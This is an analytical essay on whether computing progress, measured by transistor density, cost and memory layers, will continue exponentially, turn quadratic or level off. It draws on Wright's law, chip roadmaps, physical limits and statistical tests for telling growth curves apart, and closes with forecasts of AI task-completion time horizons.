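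If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate r, unit cost falls exponentially at the rate w·r. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and it holds closely in the data. Cumulative production of transistors grew by 58.2 percent a year, so Wright's law predicts that their cost should have fallen by 0.849 × 58.2, or 49.4 percent. The measured figure was 49.8. (These are logarithmic rates, so a fall of 49.8 percent means that the cost dropped by about 39 percent over a full year.)

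On this account, Wright's law produces Moore's law when output grows exponentially. If factories instead make the same number of transistors every year, cumulative production rises linearly and transistors per dollar grow as time to the power w. If annual output rises linearly, cumulative production grows with the square of time and the exponent is 2w.

Constant output is unlikely, though, because customers would have to spend less and less on transistors as they got cheaper. Constant spending is a more natural assumption. Annual output, dZ/dt, is then spending divided by unit cost, so it is proportional to Z^w. Z therefore grows as time to the power 1/(1−w), and transistors per dollar grow as time to the power w/(1−w).

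| If from now on ... | Growth exponent | Transistors | DRAM | Gain in transistors per dollar after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| annual output is constant | w | 0.85 | 0.68 | 5-fold |
| annual output rises linearly | 2w | 1.7 | 1.4 | 15-fold |
| annual spending is constant | w/(1 − w) | 5.6 | 2.1 | 35-fold |
| annual output grows exponentially | none | exponential | exponential | 140-fold |

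Constant spending on DRAM would thus make memory per dollar grow almost quadratically, and exactly so at w = 2/3. For transistors, constant spending gives an exponent of 5.6, close to the 5 that follows from constant research effort. The agreement must be partly luck, because one figure is for transistors per dollar and the other for transistors per chip. But both calculations hold the industry's money constant, one in sales and the other in research.

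The exponent for constant spending is very sensitive to w. Raising w from 0.68 to 0.85 increases it from 2.1 to 5.6, and at w = 1 growth becomes exponential. Hard drives, with w = 0.911, would have an exponent of about 10. The estimates of w aren't precise enough to give a reliable exponent. For example, dividing the fall in the cost of DRAM by the growth of its cumulative production gives 0.70 instead of 0.68, which raises the exponent from 2.1 to 2.4.

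Production may also not be what causes the improvement. Lafond and colleagues warn that lower prices may instead lead people to buy more, which raises production. They also cite studies in which technologies improved substantially with little production, and others in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. If chips behaved like that, a levelling-off of output wouldn't slow their progress.

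We can't answer this from the history of chips, because output grew too smoothly. A plain exponential trend explains the yearly changes in transistor cost almost as well as Wright's law, with a typical error of 24 percent rather than 23. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts across 62 technologies, but its accuracy while output is growing exponentially is only weak evidence of how well it will predict costs once that growth stops.

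### Whether customers keep wanting more

Output growth depends on demand, and Naik doubts that customers will always want a fixed proportion more. *Supply, demand, and technological progress* explains why the number of buyers matters more than their wealth. Suppose a product costs $10 to make, and 30 people would each pay $100 for it. Cutting the cost to $5 adds only $150 to a profit of $2,700. If instead 300 people would each pay $10, the same cut raises profit from zero to $1,500. Each round of improvement therefore needs a new and larger group of buyers who would pay just under the current price. If one of these groups is missing, firms have little reason to pay for the next improvement, even if a huge market exists at much lower prices.

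Wright's law can be used to calculate how weak demand would have to be for progress to become quadratic. Suppose that each 1 percent fall in price raises annual unit sales by ε percent, and that nothing else affects sales. The growth exponent is then w/(1 − wε). For transistors, growth is exponential when ε is 1.18 and quadratic when it is 0.68. For DRAM, the values are 1.47 and 0.97. Exponential progress therefore requires total spending to rise as the price falls. With quadratic progress, total spending on transistors falls gradually, while spending on DRAM stays nearly constant.

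If people lose interest once a technology is good enough, as Naik argues, then ε declines over time. Growth would slow from exponential towards a power of time, and the exponent would fall to two and then below it. Permanently quadratic growth requires ε to settle at one particular value, and nothing in his argument implies that it would.

New uses can also revive demand. Naik considers whether faster processors could lead to programs that need more storage, but he points out that several technologies would then have to advance together, and a delay in any of them would hold back the rest. A commenter replies that money not spent on computers goes into other research, which makes the economy richer and computing research cheaper to resume. The commenter estimates that if research resources grow by 7 percent a year, halving computing's share for ten years would delay the computers otherwise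 expected in 2044 by only about a year.

That estimate is correct if progress depends on accumulated research, as it does in Bloom and colleagues' equation, because most of an exponentially growing total was added recently. But the estimate assumes that the rest of the economy grows exponentially, which conflicts with the work on linear productivity growth.

### When better computers speed up their own improvement

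So far, research effort has come from people and money. If computers do some of the research, better chips add to the effort that produces the next generation. Suppose effective effort rises as A^f, so that f measures the strength of this feedback. Putting this into the research equation gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(f−β)

The shape parameter becomes λ = β − f. Growth is exponential if f equals β, faster than exponential if f is larger, and a power of time with exponent 1/(β − f) if f is smaller. Because β is only about 0.2 for chips, exponential growth requires only modest feedback, with each doubling of the transistor count raising effective research effort by about 15 percent. Feedback half as strong (f = 0.1) would still give an exponent of 10. Quadratic growth would require f = −0.3, meaning that better chips reduced research effort.

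In the past, the industry met this condition because better chips brought in more sales, which paid for more researchers. Research effort grew about a fifth as fast as transistor counts. It is uncertain whether AI can take over when the supply of money and people no longer grows fast enough. Jones thinks growth could speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas.

Machines could keep growth exponential with a constant human workforce if they contributed enough of the research input. Suppose computing contributes a share s, meaning that doubling the computing multiplies effective research effort by 2^s. If the computing that a fixed budget buys grows in proportion to A, then f = s, and the required share is 20 percent. If computing power rises only with the square root of the transistor count, as Pollack's rule suggests, the required share is 40 percent.

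To keep growth exponential, AI tools must keep adding about 7 percent a year to effective effort across the whole research process, including manufacturing equipment and test production as well as circuit design. Evidence that AI helps chip designers isn't enough to show that this condition holds. A tool that doubles everyone's productivity once and then stops improving leaves the exponent at 5. With such a tool, ten years of otherwise constant effort would yield an 80-fold gain instead of 14-fold from the same starting point, but the doubling time would soon lengthen again.

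Work that AI can't accelerate limits how much it can speed up research, just as sequential steps limit the speed of a program running on many cores. If waiting for test wafers from the factory keeps a tenth of the research at its old speed, effective effort can rise at most tenfold. Growing at 7 percent a year, it would reach that limit in at most 33 years. After that, growth would return to the power law for constant effort, with an exponent of about 5 if β were still 0.2.

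But feedback through investment can make growth exactly quadratic. In another model by Groth and colleagues, the quality of new equipment rises as a power b of all past investment, much as in Wright's law. Better equipment raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. With a constant workforce and a third of income going to capital, growth is exponential only if b is 2. If b is 1, the quality of equipment grows quadratically, whereas constant investment without the feedback would make it grow linearly. With the learning exponent for transistors in place of b, the growth exponent is about 1.5. The model covers all of an economy's equipment, not just computers, so it doesn't show that the feedback behind chips will make growth quadratic.

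## Do geometry and physics point to quadratic growth or to a ceiling?

Models of research and production can produce almost any growth exponent. Geometry looks like a better reason to expect an exponent of exactly 2, because transistors lie side by side on a two-dimensional surface. The usual arguments for a ceiling come from physics, namely that atoms have a fixed size and that computing gives off heat.

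### Smaller features

If transistors form a grid with spacing L, each square millimetre holds 1/L² of them, so halving the spacing quadruples the density. The square relates density to spacing, not time, so how density grows depends on how quickly L shrinks.

For density to grow quadratically, the number of features per micrometre (1/L) has to rise by the same amount every year. Starting from 10 features per micrometre and adding 10 at a time, the spacing would go from 100 nanometres to 50, 33, 25 and 20, shrinking by less at each step. Engineers instead shrank each dimension to about 0.7 of its previous size in every generation, which gives 100, 70, 49, 34 and 24 nanometres. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half, density doubled each time. Density is proportional to the square of 1/L, so its growth was still exponential, at twice the rate of 1/L.

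To check whether chip makers have now switched to adding a fixed number of features, we can use the roadmap of future chip generations published by imec, a Belgian research centre that works with manufacturers such as TSMC and Intel. For most generations, it gives two real dimensions: the gate pitch, which is the distance between neighbouring transistor gates, and the height of the standard cells from which designers assemble logic circuits. Multiplying the two gives an area whose inverse is a common proxy for logic density. The dimensions below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the starting year from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026).

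| Generation | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density (N2 = 1) | Square root of density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.54 | 1.24 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.89 | 1.37 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.36 | 1.54 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.25 | 1.80 |

If density grew quadratically, its square root would rise linearly. In imec's plans, the square root rises linearly until 2033, by about 0.053 a year, which matches a quadratic that starts from zero in 2007. It then rises faster, and density reaches 3.25 in 2038, compared with 2.7 under the quadratic.

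An exponential with a doubling time of seven years fits the table about as well. The dates aren't firm enough to choose between them. N2 could just as well start in 2025, a one-year change that would lower the growth rate of the first step from 10 percent a year to 7. Growth would then speed up over the period instead of holding steady. In any case, a threefold rise is too small to show much about the shape of a curve.

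Gate pitch and cell height, taken separately, don't support the geometric argument. Gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from A10 to A5 and contributes only a 1.2-fold gain by 2038. Cell height contributes a 2.6-fold gain, and the number of cell rows per micrometre rises by a larger amount each generation. Neither gain follows a straight line, so their product looks quadratic until 2033 partly by luck.

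Wire spacing fits a straight line better. Mujtaba's *Sub-1nm Process Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* gives ranges from another imec roadmap: 24–26 nanometres in 2025, 20–22 in 2028, 18–20 in 2031, 16–18 in 2034 and 12–16 in 2037. Starting from 40 wires per micrometre and adding about two every year stays inside all five ranges, but so does an exponential that shrinks the spacing by 11.5 percent every three years. The dates mark the end of development, not the start of production, and Always Be Curious gives a different figure for N2, 22 nanometres.

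Manufacturers' own plans are no more ambitious than imec's. TSMC says A14, due in 2028, will raise logic density by more than 20 percent over N2. Its follow-up, A13, will save another 6 percent of area (TSMC 2026). Density averaged over a whole chip grows more slowly than these logic figures because SRAM, which takes up much of a modern processor, has "virtually stopped" shrinking at the leading edge, according to SemiWiki.

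### More layers

When engineers can't fit more transistors side by side, they can stack them in layers. If they add layers at a steady rate, the number of transistors per square millimetre grows linearly. For a chip that gets one new layer every five years, the second layer doubles the number of transistors, but the third adds only 50 percent and the fourth 33 percent.

Combining layers with shrinking raises the exponent. In effect, the growth exponent counts the directions in which progress continues linearly. If features per millimetre rose linearly along both the length and the width of the chip, and layers accumulated at a steady rate too, growth would be cubic. If progress stopped along one of the three, growth would be quadratic. (The product of two straight lines is exactly proportional to a square only if both lines reach zero at the same date, but it comes closer to one over time.)

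For processors, this route to quadratic growth counts the same gain twice. It looks plausible because gate pitch has stalled while cell height and the number of layers are still improving. But imec expects cells to keep shrinking after 2033 largely because of the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), a new design that stacks the two types of transistor used in logic circuits instead of placing them side by side. The falling cell height therefore already includes the benefit of the extra layer. Going from one level of transistors to two is also a single step, so nobody can infer a steady rate from it.

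imec has a second plan, CMOS 2.0, which splits a processor into several bonded tiers, each made with the technology that suits it best. *CMOS 2.0* (2025) describes this as a way to free chip design from "the constraints of planarity". But many of the tiers would hold memory, power supply and connections to other chips, so adding tiers would not multiply the densest logic in proportion.

Flash memory, used in phones and solid-state drives, is the only kind of chip with a long record of stacking layers. According to Blocks & Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027* (2024), the number of layers grew exponentially from 24 in 2014 to 238 in 2022, or 33 percent a year. The manufacturer Kioxia extrapolated this trend to 1,000 layers by 2027.

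Growth has since slowed. SK Hynix is preparing to mass-produce a 375-layer chip in 2026, according to Wccftech's *SK Hynix Races Samsung to 400+ Layer NAND*, but the old trend would have reached about 750 layers. Manufacturers added about 27 layers a year up to 2022 and about 34 a year since then, so growth over the whole record is now closer to linear than exponential. TrendForce considers Kioxia's plan still on track, but meeting it would require more than doubling today's layer counts within about a year.

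Samsung is aiming for about 1,000 layers around 2030, according to Wccftech's *Samsung bonds two 450-layer NAND cells into one chip* (2026). Reaching that target would bring growth back to nearly 28 percent a year. Forecasts for flash have been too pessimistic before. In 2020, when chips with 96 layers were in volume production, IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) described 192 and 256 layers as merely possible. But each extra layer takes up more chip area, because its edge must stick out like a stair so that a wire can reach it.

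Processors are harder to stack than flash memory. The layers in flash have relatively large features, while every tier of logic needs several of the finest and most error-prone printing steps. If each tier had a 90 percent chance of working, a stack of ten would work only 35 percent of the time. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) calculates that defects per printing step would have to fall about tenfold with each generation to make stacking worthwhile, but they have been falling by 20 percent or less.

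Heat also limits stacking, because a chip loses heat through its surface and extra tiers don't enlarge that surface. With a fixed power budget, doubling the number of tiers halves the power available to each transistor. IEEE's 2020 roadmap estimates that keeping power density constant would lower the average clock speed from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 0.8 gigahertz in 2034. Stacking therefore suits memory, most of which is idle at any moment, better than processors. A quadratic rise in transistors per chip would not bring a quadratic rise in computation unless each operation also used less energy.

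### Expansion at the speed of light

Quadratic growth also appears in speculation about the far future. *Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow* derives a cubic limit by assuming that energy is spread evenly through space and that a civilisation expands at nearly the speed of light, c, so that its territory has a radius of c·t after time t.

Our galaxy is a disc roughly 100,000 light years across and 1,000 thick. A sphere expanding at the speed of light from the middle of the disc would reach its upper and lower faces after about 500 years, and from then on it could spread only sideways. Its volume after time t would then be about π(ct)²h, where h is the disc's thickness, so growth would be quadratic for tens of thousands of years. If only the advancing front is active, as in *If your civilization expands at a cubic rate through the universe*, each exponent falls by one, making growth quadratic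 in open space and linear in the disc.

Even this expansion has a ceiling, because space itself is expanding at an accelerating rate. Less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can see today will ever be within reach.

Physics gives one exactly quadratic limit, on the information a sphere can hold. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Sandberg, 1999), a review of the limits on very large computers, gives a bound proportional to the sphere's mass times its radius. The mass can't exceed an amount proportional to the radius, or the sphere collapses into a black hole. The maximum information is therefore proportional to the square of the radius, and for a sphere expanding at the speed of light, it grows quadratically with time. Sandberg notes, however, that other limits are far stricter in practice.

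None of this applies to chips in the next few decades, because the speed of light restricts growth only once a civilisation has used up the matter and energy nearby. Centauri Dreams' *How Far Can Civilization Go?* (2021) calculates that power consumption growing at 1 percent a year would take about 3,000 years to match the output of a star. It would match a whole galaxy after 5,000 years, which is impossible because parts of the galaxy are tens of thousands of light years away. At that growth rate, light speed becomes the limit between 3,000 and 5,000 years from now.

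The speed of light limits how computers can be designed today. At 3.5 gigahertz, light travels less than nine centimetres per clock cycle, so fast processors have to be compact. But this limit gives no reason to expect computing progress to grow with the square of time.

### The case for a ceiling

Transistors run into physical limits well before their parts shrink to the size of atoms. According to IEEE's 2020 roadmap, a gate shorter than about 12 nanometres loses control over the current. The metal contact beside it needs about 14 nanometres, and insulation brings the smallest practical gate pitch to about 38 nanometres. imec plans a gate pitch of 39 nanometres for 2038.

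Forecasts of when shrinking will end have a poor record. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported a forecast that traditional scaling would stop by about 2024. The 2020 roadmap moved the date to between 2028 and 2031, and imec now expects gate pitch to stop shrinking in 2030. But the expected minimum pitch has hardly changed since 2020, which is good evidence for a ceiling on this one dimension, at least for silicon transistors. imec hopes eventually to replace the silicon channel with materials a few atoms thick.

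Clock speed has already hit a ceiling because Dennard scaling ended. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and its switching speed. When engineers shrank every dimension to 0.7 of its size, capacitance and voltage also fell to 0.7, and switching speed rose by a factor of 1.4. Power per transistor therefore halved, and so did its area, which left the heat per square millimetre unchanged. By around 2005 engineers could no longer lower the voltage with each shrink, because transistors leaked too much current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink and speed increase would double the heat per square millimetre, so manufacturers gave up the speed increase.

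The energy used per computation also has a lower limit. The number of computations per kilowatt-hour grew exponentially between 1946 and 2009, doubling every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. This can't continue forever with ordinary computers, because the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

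Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. If each operation erases about a thousand bits (a rough guess at the logic involved), the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum energy set by Landauer's limit. Efficiency could then double about 18 more times before reaching the limit, which would take 28 years at Koomey's old pace of one doubling every 1.57 years. If efficiency instead grew quadratically, starting from a doubling time of two years, reaching the limit would take about 2,800 years.

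Landauer's limit is therefore a serious objection to continued exponential growth but almost irrelevant to quadratic growth. Computers that never erase information, known as reversible computers, can in principle use less energy than the limit, though Sandberg points out that correcting errors still takes some. Progress may slow for practical reasons long before it reaches the limit. IEEE's 2020 roadmap forecasts that the energy per switching operation will fall by only 11 percent per generation up to 2034. At that rate efficiency doubles about every 17 years, not counting gains from better chip design.

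Cost could set a lower ceiling than physics does. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the price of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. Manufacturers could afford this while transistor density doubled every two years, because a factory that cost twice as much made four times as many transistors from the same number of wafers (the silicon discs used to make chips). If density doubles only every seven years, as on imec's roadmap, the capital cost per transistor rises by about a third every four years.

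The same problem appears in the cost of processing a wafer. IEEE's roadmap sets a target of keeping the increase below 30 percent per generation. Most of imec's planned steps save only about 20 percent of the area, so a 30 percent increase would make each transistor about 3 to 6 percent more expensive. To keep the cost per transistor from rising, wafer costs could increase by no more than about 25 percent per generation.

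Exponentially rising factory costs would eventually make any power-law progress unaffordable, including quadratic progress. But Rock's law describes a period when a new generation arrived about every two years. If costs rise with each generation rather than each year, they will rise more slowly when generations arrive less often. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis complains that costs keep increasing while improvements level off, but adds that the semiconductor industry has a long history of proving such pessimists wrong.

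### How distant the absolute limit is

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how powerful a computer the laws of nature allow. A system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because each one then runs proportionally slower.

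Lloyd gets the largest possible E by treating the computer's entire mass as energy, using E = mc². One kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He says real laptops fall far short of this because almost all their energy is in the mass of their particles, where it is unavailable for computing, and because they use billions of electrons to store a single bit.

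The limit is about 5 × 10³⁵ times the speed of an H100. If speeds doubled every two years, computers would reach it in about 240 years. Quadratic growth starting from the same doubling time would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ years, some 300 million times the age of the universe.

Lloyd warns that we may never reach these limits. Magnus Vinding (2020), in *The future of growth*, expects engineering and economics to stop Moore's law much earlier, and notes that silicon transistors are already close to their physical limits. Around the turn of the century, Lloyd calculated that two more decades of exponential improvement would produce computers that process information on individual atoms, with about 10²³ bits. Nothing in physics ruled this out, but more than two decades later the largest chips have around 10¹² transistors.

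So the absolute ceiling is no reason to expect computing progress to level off this century. If a ceiling matters soon, it will be the limit of a particular technology, such as the minimum gate pitch of silicon transistors.

### Successive S-curves

Kurzweil responds to such ceilings by arguing that each technology follows its own S-curve, while its successors keep total performance growing. His chart shows computing speed rising by a factor of about 10¹⁴ between 1900 and 2000 across five technologies, or doubling roughly every two years. More recently, after clock speeds levelled off, the switch to several cores kept total performance rising because many large jobs, such as answering web searches, divide easily among processors.

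Business strategy can reinforce the pattern. Sales of a new technology often follow an S-curve too, because each user persuades others until few are left to persuade. Firms therefore try to move to the next technology while its sales are still growing exponentially, and the revenue pays for further improvement.

Past successor technologies kept growth roughly exponential, but this required them to arrive on time and bring large enough gains. If each technology rises quickly to its own ceiling and growth then stalls until a successor arrives, the long-run shape of overall growth depends on how long the stalls last and how large each gain is.

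| When successors arrive | What each one brings | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| every 10 years | a 4-fold gain | exponential |
| 10, 20, 40 and 80 years after the start | a 4-fold gain | quadratic |
| every 10 years | gains of 4-fold, 2.25-fold, 1.78-fold, 1.56-fold ... | quadratic |
| every 10 years | the same absolute amount | linear |
| every 10 years | half the amount added by the one before | levels off |

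Quadratic growth can thus arise if successors take longer to arrive or bring smaller gains, even if no single technology grows quadratically. But the gains have to shrink in a particular way. If they shrink too quickly, the total approaches a ceiling even if new technologies keep arriving, so a series of S-curves can itself add up to an S-curve.

Chip generations are arriving less often and bringing smaller gains. A new generation used to arrive about every two years and double the density. Tom's Hardware now puts the interval at three years, and most steps on imec's roadmap bring gains of 22 to 26 percent. Because those planned gains don't shrink over time, the roadmap as a whole still looks like a slow exponential.

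Delays could change that. In 2020, IEEE expected manufacturers to be able to stack the two types of transistor in 2028, eight years later. SemiWiki expected 2029. imec's 2026 roadmap gives 2033, still seven years away. The A7 generation has also slipped from around 2030, the date given in Tom's Hardware's *Imec Presents Sub-1nm Process and Transistor Roadmap Until 2036*. TSMC has postponed A16, a process closer to production, to 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026).

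Growth would become quadratic if each generation took only slightly longer to arrive than the last. If every generation raises density by 25 percent, growth is exponential when the generations are evenly spaced and quadratic when each wait is 12 percent longer than the one before. A wait of two and a half years would then grow to just under four years after four more generations.

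## How can one test which curve the data follow?

If density grew quadratically, the waits between chip generations would lengthen, perhaps starting at 2.5, 2.8 and 3.1 years, which look like ordinary delays. Telling the curves apart therefore requires a long record, and the analyst should set the rules of the test before looking at the result.

### The test in four steps

The analyst first chooses a measure and decides which chips to count. In their 2011 study of computing, Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that outdid every earlier one. Their data had gaps, and missing ordinary machines don't affect a series of record holders. But if progress stops, the series gains no new points, and the old ones still lie on an exponential. A list of record clock speeds, for example, could look exponential because it had few entries after 2004. To avoid this, the analyst can repeat the standing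 record for each year in which nobody beats it. An average over all chips doesn't have this problem, but it depends on the mix of products, so a boom in small, cheap chips can lower it even while engineering improves.

Exponential growth gives a straight line on a plot of the logarithm against time, and quadratic growth gives one on a plot of the square root against time. The test doesn't require knowing the quadratic's origin, which is the date at which the square-root line, extended backwards, reaches zero. For a quadratic that starts at 1 with a two-year doubling time, the square root at five-year intervals is 1, 1.87, 2.73 and 3.60, so it rises by about 0.87 each time. The natural logarithm rises by 1.25, then 0.76, then 0.55. These plots are only a first check, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over one or two doublings.

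A regression can then measure the curvature. In the λ family the growth rate is c·y^(−λ), so

log(growth rate) = log c − λ·log y

On a plot of the logarithm of the relative growth rate against the logarithm of the level y, the slope is 0 for exponential growth, −1/2 for quadratic growth and −1 for linear growth. For a logistic curve with ceiling K, the slope is −y/(K − y), which reaches −1/2 when y is a third of K and keeps falling as y grows.

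This regression is biased towards finding a slowdown. If the estimate of one year's level is too high, the growth rate from that year to the next comes out too low. This pairs a high level with slow growth, which makes the slope negative even if growth is exponential. Pairing each growth rate with the average of the two log levels removes most of the bias. Measuring growth over several years at a time also helps, because the log of the growth rate is undefined for a year with no growth.

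The last step is to fit whole curves to the logarithm of the data. The candidates should include a plain exponential, an exponential that switches to either a slower exponential or a power of time, and a logistic. The fitting procedure estimates the switch date along with the other parameters. It should also estimate the growth exponent n, rather than fix it at 2, so that the result comes with a margin of error. An exponent of 2.2 ± 0.3 would support the quadratic claim, while 4 ± 3 would be too uncertain to distinguish quadratic growth from most alternatives.

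Extra parameters make it easier to fit the data, so the comparison needs a penalty for them. The two usual ones are the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria:

AIC = 2k − 2·ln L

BIC = k·ln N − 2·ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, N is the number of data points and L is the likelihood, which is how probable the fitted curve makes the observed data. Lower scores are better. Under AIC, an extra parameter has to make the data at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including. Under BIC with 20 data points, the figure is 4.5. BIC is stricter than AIC when there are more than seven data points. The scores may still be too close to rank the curves, as they were when Nagy and colleagues compared several faster-than-exponential curves.

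### Errors that look like a change of curve

Standard regression assumes that each year's error is independent of the last, but a technology that is ahead of its trend this year will probably be ahead next year too. Nagy and colleagues allowed for this by letting the correlation between two errors fade exponentially with the time between them. If correlations fade with a time constant of three years, 20 annual readings give an estimate of the average level only about as precise as four independent readings would.

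Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, go further and treat progress as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here yₜ is the logarithm of unit cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. In a random walk, unlike an ordinary regression, a shock in one year shifts every later year, so the series can drift away from its old trend and appear to have changed course even if μ is the same. For transistors, they estimate that the logarithm of cost fell by an average of 0.50 a year, with a typical deviation of 0.24. Across their technologies, successive yearly changes were also positively correlated. With shocks of this size and correlation, a ten-year average would still be uncertain by about 0.10, so a decade averaging 0.40 would be weak evidence of a slowdown.

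Searching for the switch date can also produce a false break, because trying every possible date will turn up one that improves the fit even if the growth rate never changed. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that one can tell "any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Letting a computer pick the date removes the human preference, but when it tries many dates, one can still fit well by chance. A fair test is to generate thousands of artificial exponential series with the same noise, run the same search on each and count how often it finds an equally convincing break.

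A different problem with the logistic is that its ceiling barely affects the early data. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives this as a reason for not fitting logistic curves to METR's measurements of AI progress. METR had seen no slowdown, and without one, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. For example, suppose two logistics both start at 1 with a two-year doubling time, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 5.50 and 5.64, so a measurement error of less than 3 percent could change the estimated ceiling tenfold.

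### How soon the curves separate

Suppose again that a measure has doubled every two years, and that at some date it either keeps doubling at that rate, starts growing quadratically, or follows a logistic curve with a ceiling at 100 times the current level.

| Years since the switch | Exponential | Quadratic | Logistic | Quadratic's shortfall from the exponential | Logistic's shortfall from the exponential |
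|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 9% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 38% | 3% |
| 10 | 32 | 7.5 | 25 | 77% | 22% |
| 15 | 181 | 13 | 66 | 93% | 64% |

If the data are smooth, one can detect a sharp turn from exponential to quadratic growth within about five years, but one cannot yet detect a distant logistic ceiling. With a ceiling at 1,000 times the starting level, the logistic curve would still be less than 3 percent below the exponential curve after ten years.

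Noisier series take longer to test. If a series is as noisy from year to year as transistor prices, random shocks add up to about 0.54 in logarithms after five years, slightly more than the quadratic's shortfall of 0.49 from the exponential. The quadratic's shortfall reaches twice the accumulated noise only after ten or eleven years. The logistic's shortfall takes about 19 years to do so, by which time the logistic has reached 89 percent of its ceiling. Correlated shocks would lengthen both waits.

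A quadratic is even harder to distinguish from a slower exponential, such as the one that followed when Moore's law slowed in the 1970s. If the two curves meet at the switch and again five years later, they differ by only about 10 percent in between. If they meet again after ten years instead, the gap in the middle is 27 percent. Five years of data can therefore show that growth has slowed without showing that the new curve is quadratic.

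### Scoring forecasts against the past

A curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly. A hindcast checks for this by making a forecast from data up to a past date and scoring it against what followed.

In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested six laws of how costs change, using records of 10 to 39 years for 62 technologies. For each past year, they fitted the laws to the data available by then and forecast the cost in every later year. The laws were the exponential, Wright's law, a law based on annual output, combinations of these, and Wright's law with a one-year delay. The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. In a projection for solar electricity from data up to 2009, the expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

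The law that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that it was dropped from the comparison. Another law, which had an extra parameter, made worse long-range forecasts than the others. The remaining differences between laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. Lafond and colleagues later found that forecasts from the exponential and Wright's law usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, which makes it hard to distinguish the two laws by their accuracy.

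Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. They estimated each technology's rate of progress from its five most recent yearly changes and extended it from the latest data point. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. If the yearly changes are independent, the expected squared error, measured in units of the yearly noise, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m)

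where m is the number of yearly changes used and τ is how many years ahead the forecast looks. The term τ comes from new shocks, and τ²/m comes from misjudging the rate of progress. With m = 5 the two are equal at five years, but at 20 years the second is four times as large. The actual errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts. They were about twice as large, though, which Farmer and Lafond explain by the correlation between successive changes.

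Forecasts also improved when they used more history, up to 16 yearly changes, the most that enough of the series had. This is evidence that growth rates were fairly constant, since under quadratic growth the older data would make a forecast too optimistic. The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, although fewer series were long enough to test this.

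These results support exponential growth as a default, but they are weaker evidence against quadratic growth than they seem. Neither study tested a power of time, such as a quadratic. Most of the technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample also improve by less than about 12 percent a year, and at such slow rates it takes decades to tell an exponential from a quadratic. For a technology improving by 7 percent a year, a quadratic that starts at the same rate is only 19 percent below the exponential after 15 years. Farmer and Lafond also chose their 53 technologies by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster at the time could not have done, so technologies whose progress stopped early were less likely to be included.

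### Do forecasters expect levelling-off too early?

Scott Alexander (2026), in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects that forecasters tend to expect this around the time of their own analysis. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon stabilise, but they kept falling. Official energy outlooks repeatedly forecast that the growth of solar power would level out, but it continued. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, similarly reports that expert judgement and formulas based on Moore's and Wright's laws both tended to underestimate how fast the costs of six energy technologies would fall.

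Alexander's main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which reanalyses METR's "time horizon". An AI model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. Ge and colleagues fitted a single logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and put its inflection point at 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and models released around then had horizons of about two hours, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours.

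Their paper is dated 9 February 2026. On 20 February METR added a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower end was above the implied ceiling.

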